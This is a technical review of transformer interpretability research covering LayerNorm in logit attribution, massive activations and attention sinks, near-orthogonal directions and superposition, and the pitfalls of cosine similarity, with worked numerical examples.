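Direct logit attribution freezes the final normalisation's divisor, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they calculated the head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the divisor frozen. They also subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the divisor, and measured how much that logit changed. Across 1,000 texts, the average gap between the two results was 49 percent of the average size of the recomputed effect.

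They then replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant, one place at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. In the resulting version of GPT-2 small, the gap was zero, as follows from the algebra. Across the GPT-2 family, this change raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 on one set of texts. The modified models are convenient to study, but an attribution that is exact for a modified model isn't necessarily exact for the original.

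Some components affect the logits almost entirely by changing LayerNorm's divisor. Suppose a neuron doubles the length of the final stream by writing along a direction that the unembedding ignores. If we freeze the divisor, the neuron's attribution to every logit is zero. In the actual model, the divisor doubles and the logits halve. If there are only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2, the probability of the first falls from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-2 has neurons that regulate confidence in roughly this way. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of them at their average values, the loss rose in GPT-2 Medium but did not change in a version without LayerNorm, which was also more confident in its predictions than the original.

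The divisor doesn't explain all the error in attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping an activation between two prompts by multiplying the change in the activation by the output's gradient. Researchers had blamed normalisation for much of this error because the gradient through the divisor is zero in the direction of the residual stream vector. But in GPT-2 small, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, so the remaining error probably comes from other non-linear parts of the model.

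## Massive activations

In most language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream grow to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others at a few tokens, usually including the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) gave the first systematic account of these massive activations and reported some 100,000 times larger than other activations. As a rule of thumb, the paper counts an activation as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median for its layer. The values stayed nearly constant whatever the input, so they act like bias terms, the constants that many networks add to a layer's output. The Adam optimizer favors the coordinate axes, which may explain why the large values occur in single coordinates.

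### From an early block to a late one

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through each attention and feed-forward block. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64, the feed-forward block of the second layer, writes the large values. Later blocks add amounts roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the values hardly change for most of the network. Block 62 then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels them shortly before the unembedding. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 writes the values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

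Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, that massive activations appear suddenly. In Qwen3-4B, the first token looks ordinary until layer 7, whose feed-forward block produces the massive activation. The normalisation before that block contributes too, because the first token's largest coordinates line up with the largest learned gains. Shi and colleagues present a single layer of origin as the general pattern, but there are exceptions, such as Qwen2.5 7B, where Shangwen Sun and colleagues list both blocks 8 and 10 as writing the values.

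### The feed-forward block as a quadratic form

The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen have two input matrices, and they multiply the results together:

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the normalised stream, ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)). For large positive inputs SiLU returns almost exactly its input, so SiLU(5) = 4.97, while SiLU(−5) = −0.03. Shangwen Sun and colleagues observed that at tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its input very little overall. If we ignore it, a neuron with gate row g and up row u has the value (g · h)(u · h), and output coordinate k is a weighted sum of such products. Any sum of this kind is a quadratic form:

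y_k ≈ hᵀS_k h = λ1(s1 · h)² + λ2(s2 · h)² + …

S_k is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors s1, s2, … with eigenvalues λ1, λ2, …. For the massive output coordinates, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest, which is not the case for most coordinates. This happens because W_down has unusually large entries for certain neurons, and the gate and up rows of those neurons are nearly parallel. If the two rows have length one and cosine c, a neuron with output weight w contributes a term with eigenvalues w(c + 1)/2 and w(c − 1)/2. When the rows are parallel, c = 1 and the only nonzero eigenvalue is w.

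With one dominant eigenvector s of length one, the output is about λ(s · h)². Since h has norm √d, this equals

y_k ≈ λ d cos²θ

where θ is the angle between s and h. The last formula in the paper's derivation gives λ√d cos θ instead, which loses the square. The difference is large. For d = 4,096 and a cosine of 0.5, the correct value is 1,024λ, and the printed formula gives 32λ. The square also explains why so few tokens are affected. The squared projections of h on d perpendicular axes add up to d, so they average 1. A token with an average projection on s therefore gets an output of λ, while a perfectly aligned token gets 4,096λ.

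The massive coordinates of a model share nearly the same eigenvector s. A token aligned with s therefore makes them all large at once, with sizes proportional to their eigenvalues.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that ignoring SiLU is approximately valid in only one of the six models they tested. They traced massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's normalised input. In one Llama-3.2-1B example, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four, and no other coordinate of the first token reached 2. They then fed the block random inputs with a few large values. Moving the largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other coordinates did not.

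These results change the details of the quadratic account but not its main idea. When one input coordinate x becomes large and positive, SiLU passes on a neuron's value if its gate weight for x is positive and nearly silences the neuron if that weight is negative. The output then grows as x², even though SiLU is far from the identity for the silenced neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, one neuron, whose trigger direction happens to be a coordinate axis, accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared coefficients in the resulting sum.

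### Why the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of 1. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the first token's normalised vector in every text, and in the early layers this map turns the vector towards the trigger direction. Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed each token of the vocabulary at the start of a text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share exceeded 98 percent in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

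Full stops and line breaks that appear later in a text can develop massive activations. In the early layers, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many heads, so they go through nearly the same linear map as the first token.

### From massive activations to attention sinks

After normalisation, tokens with massive activations give later blocks almost identical inputs. Suppose a token has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates that are each 1 or −1. Its norm is √1,004,095 ≈ 1,002, so RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by 64 / 1,002 ≈ 0.064. The large coordinate becomes 63.9, and the others shrink to 0.064 in size, whereas without the large coordinate they would have stayed at 1. A second token with the same large coordinate and the opposite sign in all 4,095 others still has a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the first. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarities between real tokens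 with massive activations approach 1 after block 4.

Because the normalised vector is nearly constant, each head computes nearly the same key for it in every text. Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must give weight to some token even when no earlier token is useful. If the head's queries have a large dot product with this key, the token with the massive activation receives most of the weight and becomes an attention sink. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) repeats the common view that massive activations cause attention sinks in this way.

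However, models can form attention sinks without massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30 percent of the head's attention on average.

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
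|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One input-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
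| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalisation reduced massive activations by a factor of 7 to 42 and left most sinks in place. Training only on positions with a long context produced far fewer sinks but made the activations ten times larger. Kaul and colleagues' change to softmax removed the sinks without removing the large activations.

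Increasing the number of coordinates per head from 8 to 128 also raised the share of heads with a sink from 4.1 to 46.0 percent. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that a larger space makes it easier to separate the sink's key from the other keys. The type of feed-forward block mattered less than the quadratic account might suggest. In a model with only attention blocks, activations still reached 637, building up over several layers.

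### Gates and attention residuals

A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so the head can contribute almost nothing without sending its attention to a sink. The table shows that the gate must depend on the current activations and differ between heads to remove most sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites similar results from a 15-billion-parameter model. There, a separate gate for each head cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations, but 30.1 percent of attention still went to the first token.

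Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce gating's effect on attention sinks in models of about a million parameters. Gating lowered average attention to the first token from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, but separate training runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent. Their gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model, so the result is weak evidence about gates that have learned to close.

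They also tested Attention Residuals, the Kimi design in which layers take weighted averages of earlier outputs. Adding it to a model that mixes softmax with linear attention reduced the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on the first token stayed at about a fifth. A design without a running total might well carry fewer large values forward, but this is weak evidence because neither model learned the retrieval task.

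Changing the training objective had a clearer effect. When the loss covered only the final answer, the ungated model put 4.9 percent of its attention on the first token. This figure varied little between runs, and accuracy did not fall. The result fits the idea that sinks form when a model has to produce an output at many positions that have little useful context.

### Removing them from a trained model

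Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, set the three most massive coordinates to zero or to their median for the layer after every layer. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the first token fell from 67.5 to 4.9 percent. In GPT-2 it stayed at about 55 percent, and in Pythia-410m it rose from 64 to 71 percent. Massive activations therefore seem to sustain the attention sinks in Llama, while the other two models maintain them in some other way. Li attributes the difference to Llama's RMSNorm and its full use of rotary position embeddings, but the three models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

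All three models broke down. The loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama, while clamping three random coordinates added at most 0.18. Llama's loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 from guessing uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens.

The random coordinates are a weak control, though, because clamping an ordinary coordinate barely changes a vector's length, while clamping a massive one can make the vector many times shorter. In the example with one coordinate of 1,000, setting it to zero would make every other coordinate about 16 times larger after normalisation. Some of the damage may therefore come from giving later blocks vectors unlike any they received in training. Li also used only eight text sequences.

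Replacing massive activations with their average values is a less disruptive test than removing them, because it keeps the constant and removes only the variation. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which removing the activations could make a model fail, while replacing them with their averages could preserve its function. The model evidently depends on the large values but not on any information they carry about the text, as we would expect of a bias.

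### What they might be for

Shangwen Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as a side effect of the pre-norm design, because models without them predict text equally well. This is consistent with trained models depending on them, since a finished model can rely on a value that a slightly different design would never have produced. The main limit of the evidence is that it measures quality only by perplexity, which could miss the loss of a particular ability.

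Others think massive activations do something useful. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that they limit how much tokens mix. Attention to a sink token doesn't mix ordinary tokens with each other, and massive activations keep the sink token from mixing with ordinary ones. Removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back even when massive activations were fully suppressed. A plausible explanation is that attending to the first token is harmless only if the head copies little from it, and removing the value vector ensures that the head copies nothing.

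*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations reduce the gradients that build up at attention sinks during training. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which flow backwards through the network. A token that receives attention from many later tokens also receives gradients from them, mainly through its value vector. The derivative of RMSNorm is proportional to 1 / ρ, where ρ is the root mean square of the stream's coordinates, so the gradient passed back is smaller when the vector is longer. In the example with one coordinate of 1,000, ρ is 15.7. Without that coordinate it would be 1, so the massive activation reduces the gradient about 16-fold.

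McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the prediction by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient's size times ρ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the gradient depended on the whole vector's length and not on any particular coordinate. They also describe an experiment behind the gradient proposal, in which weakening the gradient through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. This is better evidence than the gating results in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026). Gating Pythia-410M reduced its sinks, value gradients and massive activations together, so those results don't show which of them drives the others.

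The gradient proposal and the side-effect view may both be right. Massive activations could damp gradients in a standard pre-norm model, while extra normalisation or a gate makes the damping unnecessary.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested a more specific version of the side-effect view, that massive activations arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. If so, a separate stream for the answer should remove them. Vemula added an answer stream to models of 160 and 290 million parameters. Blocks could add to this stream but never overwrite it, and the unembedding read only from it. In the larger model, the average size of the largest coordinate was 7.0 times the median in the answer stream, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. But this coordinate was still 3.4 times larger at the first token than on average over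 all tokens, and a stronger penalty on writing to the answer stream raised this ratio to 4.7.

Vemula concludes that the model needs massive activations and rebuilds them wherever it reads its answer, but results from the standard model make this hard to accept. At the first token, that model's largest coordinate was only 1.01 times its average size, so the outlier that the new design was supposed to remove wasn't concentrated there. The ratio of 28 is also far below the usual threshold of 1,000. And since the blocks in the two-stream model still normalise their inputs, the experiment doesn't test whether pre-norm is responsible. Experiments on other architectures may help, since *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that almost all existing work concerns models with full softmax attention.

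### How they grow during training

Massive activations are absent from a newly initialised model. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed them through the training of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, by dividing the largest activation in each layer by the median. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. In middle layers the ratio usually rose throughout training, while in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then fell. One formula described both patterns:

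ratio = A exp(−λx) log(x) + K, where x = γt + t0

Here t is the training step, and A, λ, K, γ and t0 are constants fitted separately to each layer. The formula explained 98.4 percent of the variation on average across 188 layers. But a formula with five free constants can fit many smooth curves, and the researchers have no theoretical reason for this one. McClendon and colleagues add that the ratio can keep rising while the massive activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster.

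They identify weight decay as a cause of the later decline. When they continued training from near the peak, the median size of the activations kept growing without weight decay but fell by 11 percent with it, even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay setting, so quadrupling the setting would halve the peak. In Shangwen Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, removing weight decay also raised the largest activation, from 3,818 to 12,275.

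Chance largely determines which coordinates become massive. Three Pythia-410m models that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinates in common. In the standard one, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

### Checking for them in an analysis

A single token can dominate a mean or a principal component. Suppose 100 tokens have activations of width 4,096, and every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 across the tokens. Setting one coordinate of the first token to 1,000 raises that coordinate's mean to about 10 and its variance to about 9,900, while the other 4,095 coordinates have a total variance of 4,095. The first principal component then explains about 71 percent of the variance and mostly separates the first token from the rest. Cosine similarities and estimates of dimension change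 too, so it is worth checking which tokens and coordinates contribute most before interpreting any of these measurements.

Massive activations can distort differences of means when prompts vary in length. If a researcher averages over all tokens, a coordinate of 1,000 at the first token adds 20 to the mean of a 50-token prompt and 10 to the mean of a 100-token prompt. The difference in means between short and long prompts would then have a large component along that coordinate, whatever the prompts were about.

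The simplest precaution is to analyse the first token separately. The first token also causes problems when it is the word under study. Qwen3-4B has no special token to mark the start of a text, so single words given to it on their own all produce nearly the same vector in the middle layers. Putting neutral text before the word avoids this.

Leaving out the first token isn't always enough, because delimiters can also have massive activations, and McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position varies between training runs. Listing the tokens with the largest norms at each layer will find any others. The coordinates differ between models, so they also have to come from the model under study. Shangwen Sun and colleagues, and independently Li, found coordinates 788, 1,384 and 4,062 in Llama 3 8B.

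Results are easier to interpret when a paper reports them both with and without the extreme coordinates. For a measurement such as PCA, a researcher can drop those coordinates. For an experiment that runs the rest of the model, it is safer to replace them with their averages at the same layer and kind of token than to set them to zero, which can break the model for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Shi and colleagues instead masked, at the input to attention, some of the coordinates that have large normalisation gains. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this weakened the attention sinks and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 percent.

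## Why random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal

Two random directions in a residual stream with thousands of coordinates are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas in three-dimensional space they can easily lie close together. The residual stream has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has coordinates, and many researchers think language models use this room to store features.

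### The cosine of two random directions

A random unit vector u in d dimensions is equally likely to point in any direction. To find its cosine similarity with another direction, we can rotate the axes until the other direction is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Its mean is 0 because u and −u are equally likely. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

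The probability density of a cosine t is proportional to

(1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2)

The cosine t between a random direction and a fixed one in d dimensions has density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d − 3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. For large d the density is close to a normal curve. This density is the m = 1 case of a result in *random projection* (2019), a post on a mathematics blog. The squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed m-dimensional subspace follows a beta distribution with parameters m/2 and (d − m)/2, which has mean m/d. In GPT-2 small, a random direction typically has a cosine of about √(64/768) = 0.29 with the 64-dimensional subspace that an attention head's value matrix reads from.

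| Width d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Middle 95% of angles | Pairs with a cosine beyond ±0.1 | Largest cosine in a million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 18° to 162° | 90% | 1.000 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 86° to 94° | 0.6% | 0.190 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 88.2° to 91.8° | 1 in 7 billion | 0.082 |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 89.0° to 91.0° | 1 in 10²⁸ | 0.047 |

### The largest cosine among many pairs

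Except for d = 3, the last column comes from a bound on the tail of the distribution:

probability that the cosine exceeds ε ≤ exp(−dε²/2)

*There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, on the blog Longest path search, proves this for vectors whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d with random signs. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs. The probability that a positive quantity exceeds a threshold is at most its mean divided by the threshold. Applying this to exp(λ × the sum of the signs) bounds the probability that the dot product exceeds ε by exp(dλ²/2 − dλε), which is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals exp(−dε²/2). The same bound holds for directions drawn uniformly from the sphere.

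Among N pairs, the expected number of cosines above ε is then at most N exp(−dε²/2). This equals 1 at

ε = √(2 ln N / d)

The formula slightly overestimates the largest cosine. For a million pairs in 768 dimensions, it gives 0.190, while the largest cosine is typically about 0.175. N is the number of pairs, so 1,000 vectors give N = 499,500. To include large negative cosines, the formula uses 2N in place of N.

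Width matters much more than the number of vectors because N appears only inside a logarithm. The post *how much superposition is there* compares 100,000 concepts in GPT-2's 768 dimensions with 10 trillion in 8,192 dimensions, and finds far less interference in the larger space. The formula gives largest cosines of about 0.24 and 0.12, respectively.

### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

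A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, because orthogonal vectors are linearly independent. If we allow pairwise cosines between −ε and ε, the tail bound shows that at least exp(dε²/4) directions fit. With that many random vectors, the expected number of pairs outside this range is below one, so some choice of vectors has no such pairs.

For ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and 2 × 10¹³ in 12,288. In 768 dimensions it guarantees only 6, fewer than the 768 coordinate axes. The guaranteed number grows exponentially in d, but the bound is useful only when dε² is large. Exponential growth also requires allowing positive cosines. As Longest path search points out, at most 2d vectors can have pairwise cosines that are all zero or negative, and at most 11 can have pairwise cosines of −0.1 or lower.

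Nobody knows the maximum number of nearly orthogonal vectors for most dimensions, because the question is a version of the unsolved sphere-packing problem. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, computed an upper limit from the surface area of the sphere. For 768 dimensions and ε = 0.1, it is about 10¹³⁴. This limit is of little use, because the same calculation gives a limit of about 10¹¹⁷ for exactly orthogonal vectors, when the correct number is 768.

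In Luisto's simulations, the best set of 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions had no pair with a cosine above 0.082 in absolute value, whereas 8,000 random vectors would reach about 0.22. One successful method treated the vectors as particles that repel each other and moved them apart step by step.

Careful placement can remove the extreme cosines, but it can't do much about the typical ones. Put k directions side by side as the columns of a matrix. Its squared singular values add up to k, and at most d of them are non-zero. The squared dot products between all the columns add up to the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, which is at least k²/d. Subtracting the k dot products of columns with themselves gives

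average squared cosine ≥ (k − d) / (d(k − 1))

For k = 8,000 and d = 768, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.034, barely below the 0.036 of random directions.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

People often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma as the source of these counts, but it is about something else. It says that a set of k given points can move to a space of lower dimension with little change in the distances between them. In the version that Luisto uses, if 0 < ε < 1 and

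d > 8 ln k / ε²

then some linear map L into d dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Lx − Ly‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

for every pair of points x and y in the set. A suitably scaled random projection works with positive probability. The original dimension doesn't appear in the condition. For ε = 0.1, 10,000 images of a million pixels each need about 7,400 dimensions, and a million such images need about 11,000.

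The constant 8 comes from lecture notes. Luisto lists other proofs with constants of 16, 20 and 200, and one that replaces 8/ε² with 4/(ε²/2 − ε³/3). That last version needs about 7,900 dimensions for the 10,000 images.

The lemma implies that many nearly orthogonal vectors exist, since we can apply it to the origin and the unit coordinate vectors of a very large space, but it guarantees fewer of them than the direct count does. Keeping all cosines within ±0.1 requires a distance error of at most 1/21, and the lemma then guarantees more than d vectors only above about 37,000 dimensions. (Luisto's figure of 29,748 keeps the cosines below 0.1 but allows them to fall to −0.11.) The direct count, exp(dε²/4) with ε = 0.1, passes d at about 3,200 dimensions. The lemma is weaker here because it must hold for any set of points, including points that start close together.

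### Billions of concepts in 12,000 dimensions

Nicholas Yoder's 2025 essay on how many concepts fit into GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions drew detailed criticism on Hacker News in *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, a discussion that lawrenceyan opened. The number in the title is geometrically reasonable, because the largest cosine between any two of a billion random directions in that space would be about 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees.

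The essay also gives much larger numbers, up to 10²⁰⁰ vectors. A commenter called cgadski traced the problem with these numbers to a constant, taken from a graph, that the essay sets to 0.2 for "very large spaces". The graph's labels don't make clear whether the horizontal axis shows vectors or dimensions, so the 0.2 comes from either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions. Neither case is much evidence about 10²⁰⁰ vectors in 12,000 dimensions. The direct count guarantees that many vectors only if we allow cosines up to 0.39, or angles down to 67 degrees.

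Some of the replies also miscounted. One put the capacity at 12,000 factorial, then corrected it to 2^12,000, the number of subsets of the coordinates. But the vectors for two large subsets that differ by a single coordinate have a cosine of nearly 1, so this count includes vectors that are distinct but not nearly orthogonal.

Another commenter, yorwba, questioned the essay's conclusion that 1,000 to 20,000 dimensions are more than enough for human knowledge. Many concepts are related, so a model also has to preserve which pairs are closer than others, and small errors can change that order. This objection seems right, and counting nearly orthogonal vectors doesn't show how many dimensions are needed to preserve the order.

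### Superposition

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. In their 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and co-authors showed that small networks learn to do this when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. The networks compressed a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tried to recover it:

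x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

A network trained to represent five features in two dimensions stored only the two most important ones, at right angles, when all the features were always active. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why sparsity is necessary. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes everything except feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their dot products are each 0.19, while the dot product for feature 2, which is inactive, is 0.62. The bias and ReLU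 then remove features 1 and 3 and leave only feature 2.

### Interference between active features

A wide residual stream has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a researcher reads one feature by taking a dot product with its direction while k other features are active, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Each of them adds its cosine to the reading. The cosines have mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the variances of independent terms add up, so

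interference noise = √(k/d)

For k = 100 and d = 4,096, the noise is 0.16. At a width of 768 it would be 0.36.

A feature that is present gives a reading of about 1 and an absent one about 0, so 0.5 is a natural threshold. With noise of 0.16, an absent feature's reading exceeds 0.5 about 0.07 percent of the time. If the model stores a million features, nearly 700 absent ones would appear active, alongside the 100 that are. With only 20 active features, the noise falls to 0.07 and false readings practically disappear.

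The formula for the largest cosine shows how the number of stored features M affects this limit. The largest of M noise values is about √(2 ln M) × √(k/d), and keeping it below 0.5 requires

k < d / (8 ln M)

At a width of 4,096, a model can have about 37 features active at once if it has a million in total, and about 18 if it has a trillion. Multiplying the total by a million only halves the number that can be active together, so the number active at once is usually the tighter constraint. A non-linear decoder that considers all the features jointly could handle more active features than separate dot products can.

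### Capacity and trained models

The geometry gives a model room for many features, but the model may not use it. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) used the cosines between token embeddings to try to estimate how much overlap real models tolerate. The estimate is the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, which should roughly separate unrelated pairs of tokens from related pairs such as "cat" and "cats". Dozens of open models fell into two groups. The estimate was above 0.2 in one group, mostly narrower models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and below 0.1 in the other.

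Guha then replaced the usual Johnson–Lindenstrauss count with a formula based on the number of vectors per dimension, which cut prediction error about a hundredfold. This makes sense because the first d vectors can be exactly orthogonal. Guha also reports that larger models tend to have tighter overlap limits rather than the greatest possible capacity, and leaves the reason open. Part of this trend is expected because random vectors overlap less as width grows. Their mean overlap plus two standard deviations is 2/√d, which falls from 0.072 at a width of 768 to 0.031 at 4,096.

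The estimate is also only a rough proxy for interference. About 2 percent of the values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so some pairs will exceed the estimate. It also describes embeddings, while interference depends on the directions of features and on which features are active together. Guha treats the inference from embeddings to feature interference as a hypothesis.

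Trained directions needn't be random either. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 between GPT-2 small's token embeddings, where random directions would average 0. If 100 active features each had a cosine of 0.27 with another feature, they would shift its reading by 27, while random directions would produce noise of only 0.36. A network could subtract this shift only if the number of active features stayed constant. Training could also reduce interference below the random level, by giving nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together and overlapping directions to those that rarely do.

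The d in these formulas should also be the number of dimensions the features occupy. If the features of a model of width 4,096 lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 active features would produce noise of 1, as large as the signal.

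## Where cosine similarity misleads

Cosine similarity ignores length but depends on where the origin lies and how the axes are scaled, so the average of 0.27 between GPT-2 small's token embeddings doesn't show that most tokens are related. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure which directions the later layers read.

### A shared mean

Suppose a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and every activation contains a vector c of length 3 that is perpendicular to both. The dot product of c + a and c + b is 9, and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.9. If a and b pointed in opposite directions, the cosine would still be 0.8.

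A set of vectors is anisotropic if it is concentrated in a few directions. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs. When a shared mean causes the anisotropy, centring corrects it by subtracting the mean activation μ from every vector before taking cosines. In the example, this removes c and brings the cosine back to 0.

The mean used for centring has to come from many activations. Vectors centred on their own mean add up to zero, so if n of them have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1). Whatever the vectors represent, two will always have a cosine of −1, and five of equal length will average −0.25. Steering vectors computed as differences between class means don't need centring, because the subtraction cancels the part the means share.

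### Rogue dimensions

A single large coordinate has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a massive activation, a shared coordinate of 1,000 gave two tokens a cosine of 0.992, although their other 4,095 coordinates were opposite. Centring fixes this if the large value is the same for every token, but if it varies, the cosine still mostly measures that coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates rogue dimensions. Work on massive activations explained some years later where many of them come from. Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine of 500,000 random token pairs into one contribution per coordinate. They also removed the coordinates that contributed most and computed the squared correlation between the old and new cosines, which is 1 if the removal doesn't change how pairs compare.

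| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Squared correlation, one removed | Squared correlation, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The models have 768 coordinates, so in BERT one coordinate almost entirely determined which tokens looked similar. Yet in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant coordinates to zero one at a time barely changed the predictions. (Removing extreme coordinates throughout a network is different, and can break it.)

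The most successful remedy was standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Standardising improved the agreement almost everywhere except in BERT's early layers, while subtracting the mean alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. After standardising, late layers did about as well as middle layers, although earlier studies had concluded that late layers represent word meaning poorly. A cosine that matches human ratings of word meaning may still not reflect what the model uses.

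### A free choice of scale

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that recommend products. These models learn a vector for every user and every item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. As with an attention head's queries and keys, we can multiply one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and divide the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 without changing any score. If two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), dividing their second coordinates by 10 raises the cosine similarity between them from 0 to 0.98.

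The penalty on large weights determines whether training fixes the scale of each embedding dimension. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices leaves the scale free. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scale then makes every pair of different items orthogonal. Separate penalties on the two matrices, similar to weight decay, fix the scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the most meaningful ones. Their suggestions include training on cosines directly and standardising the data beforehand.

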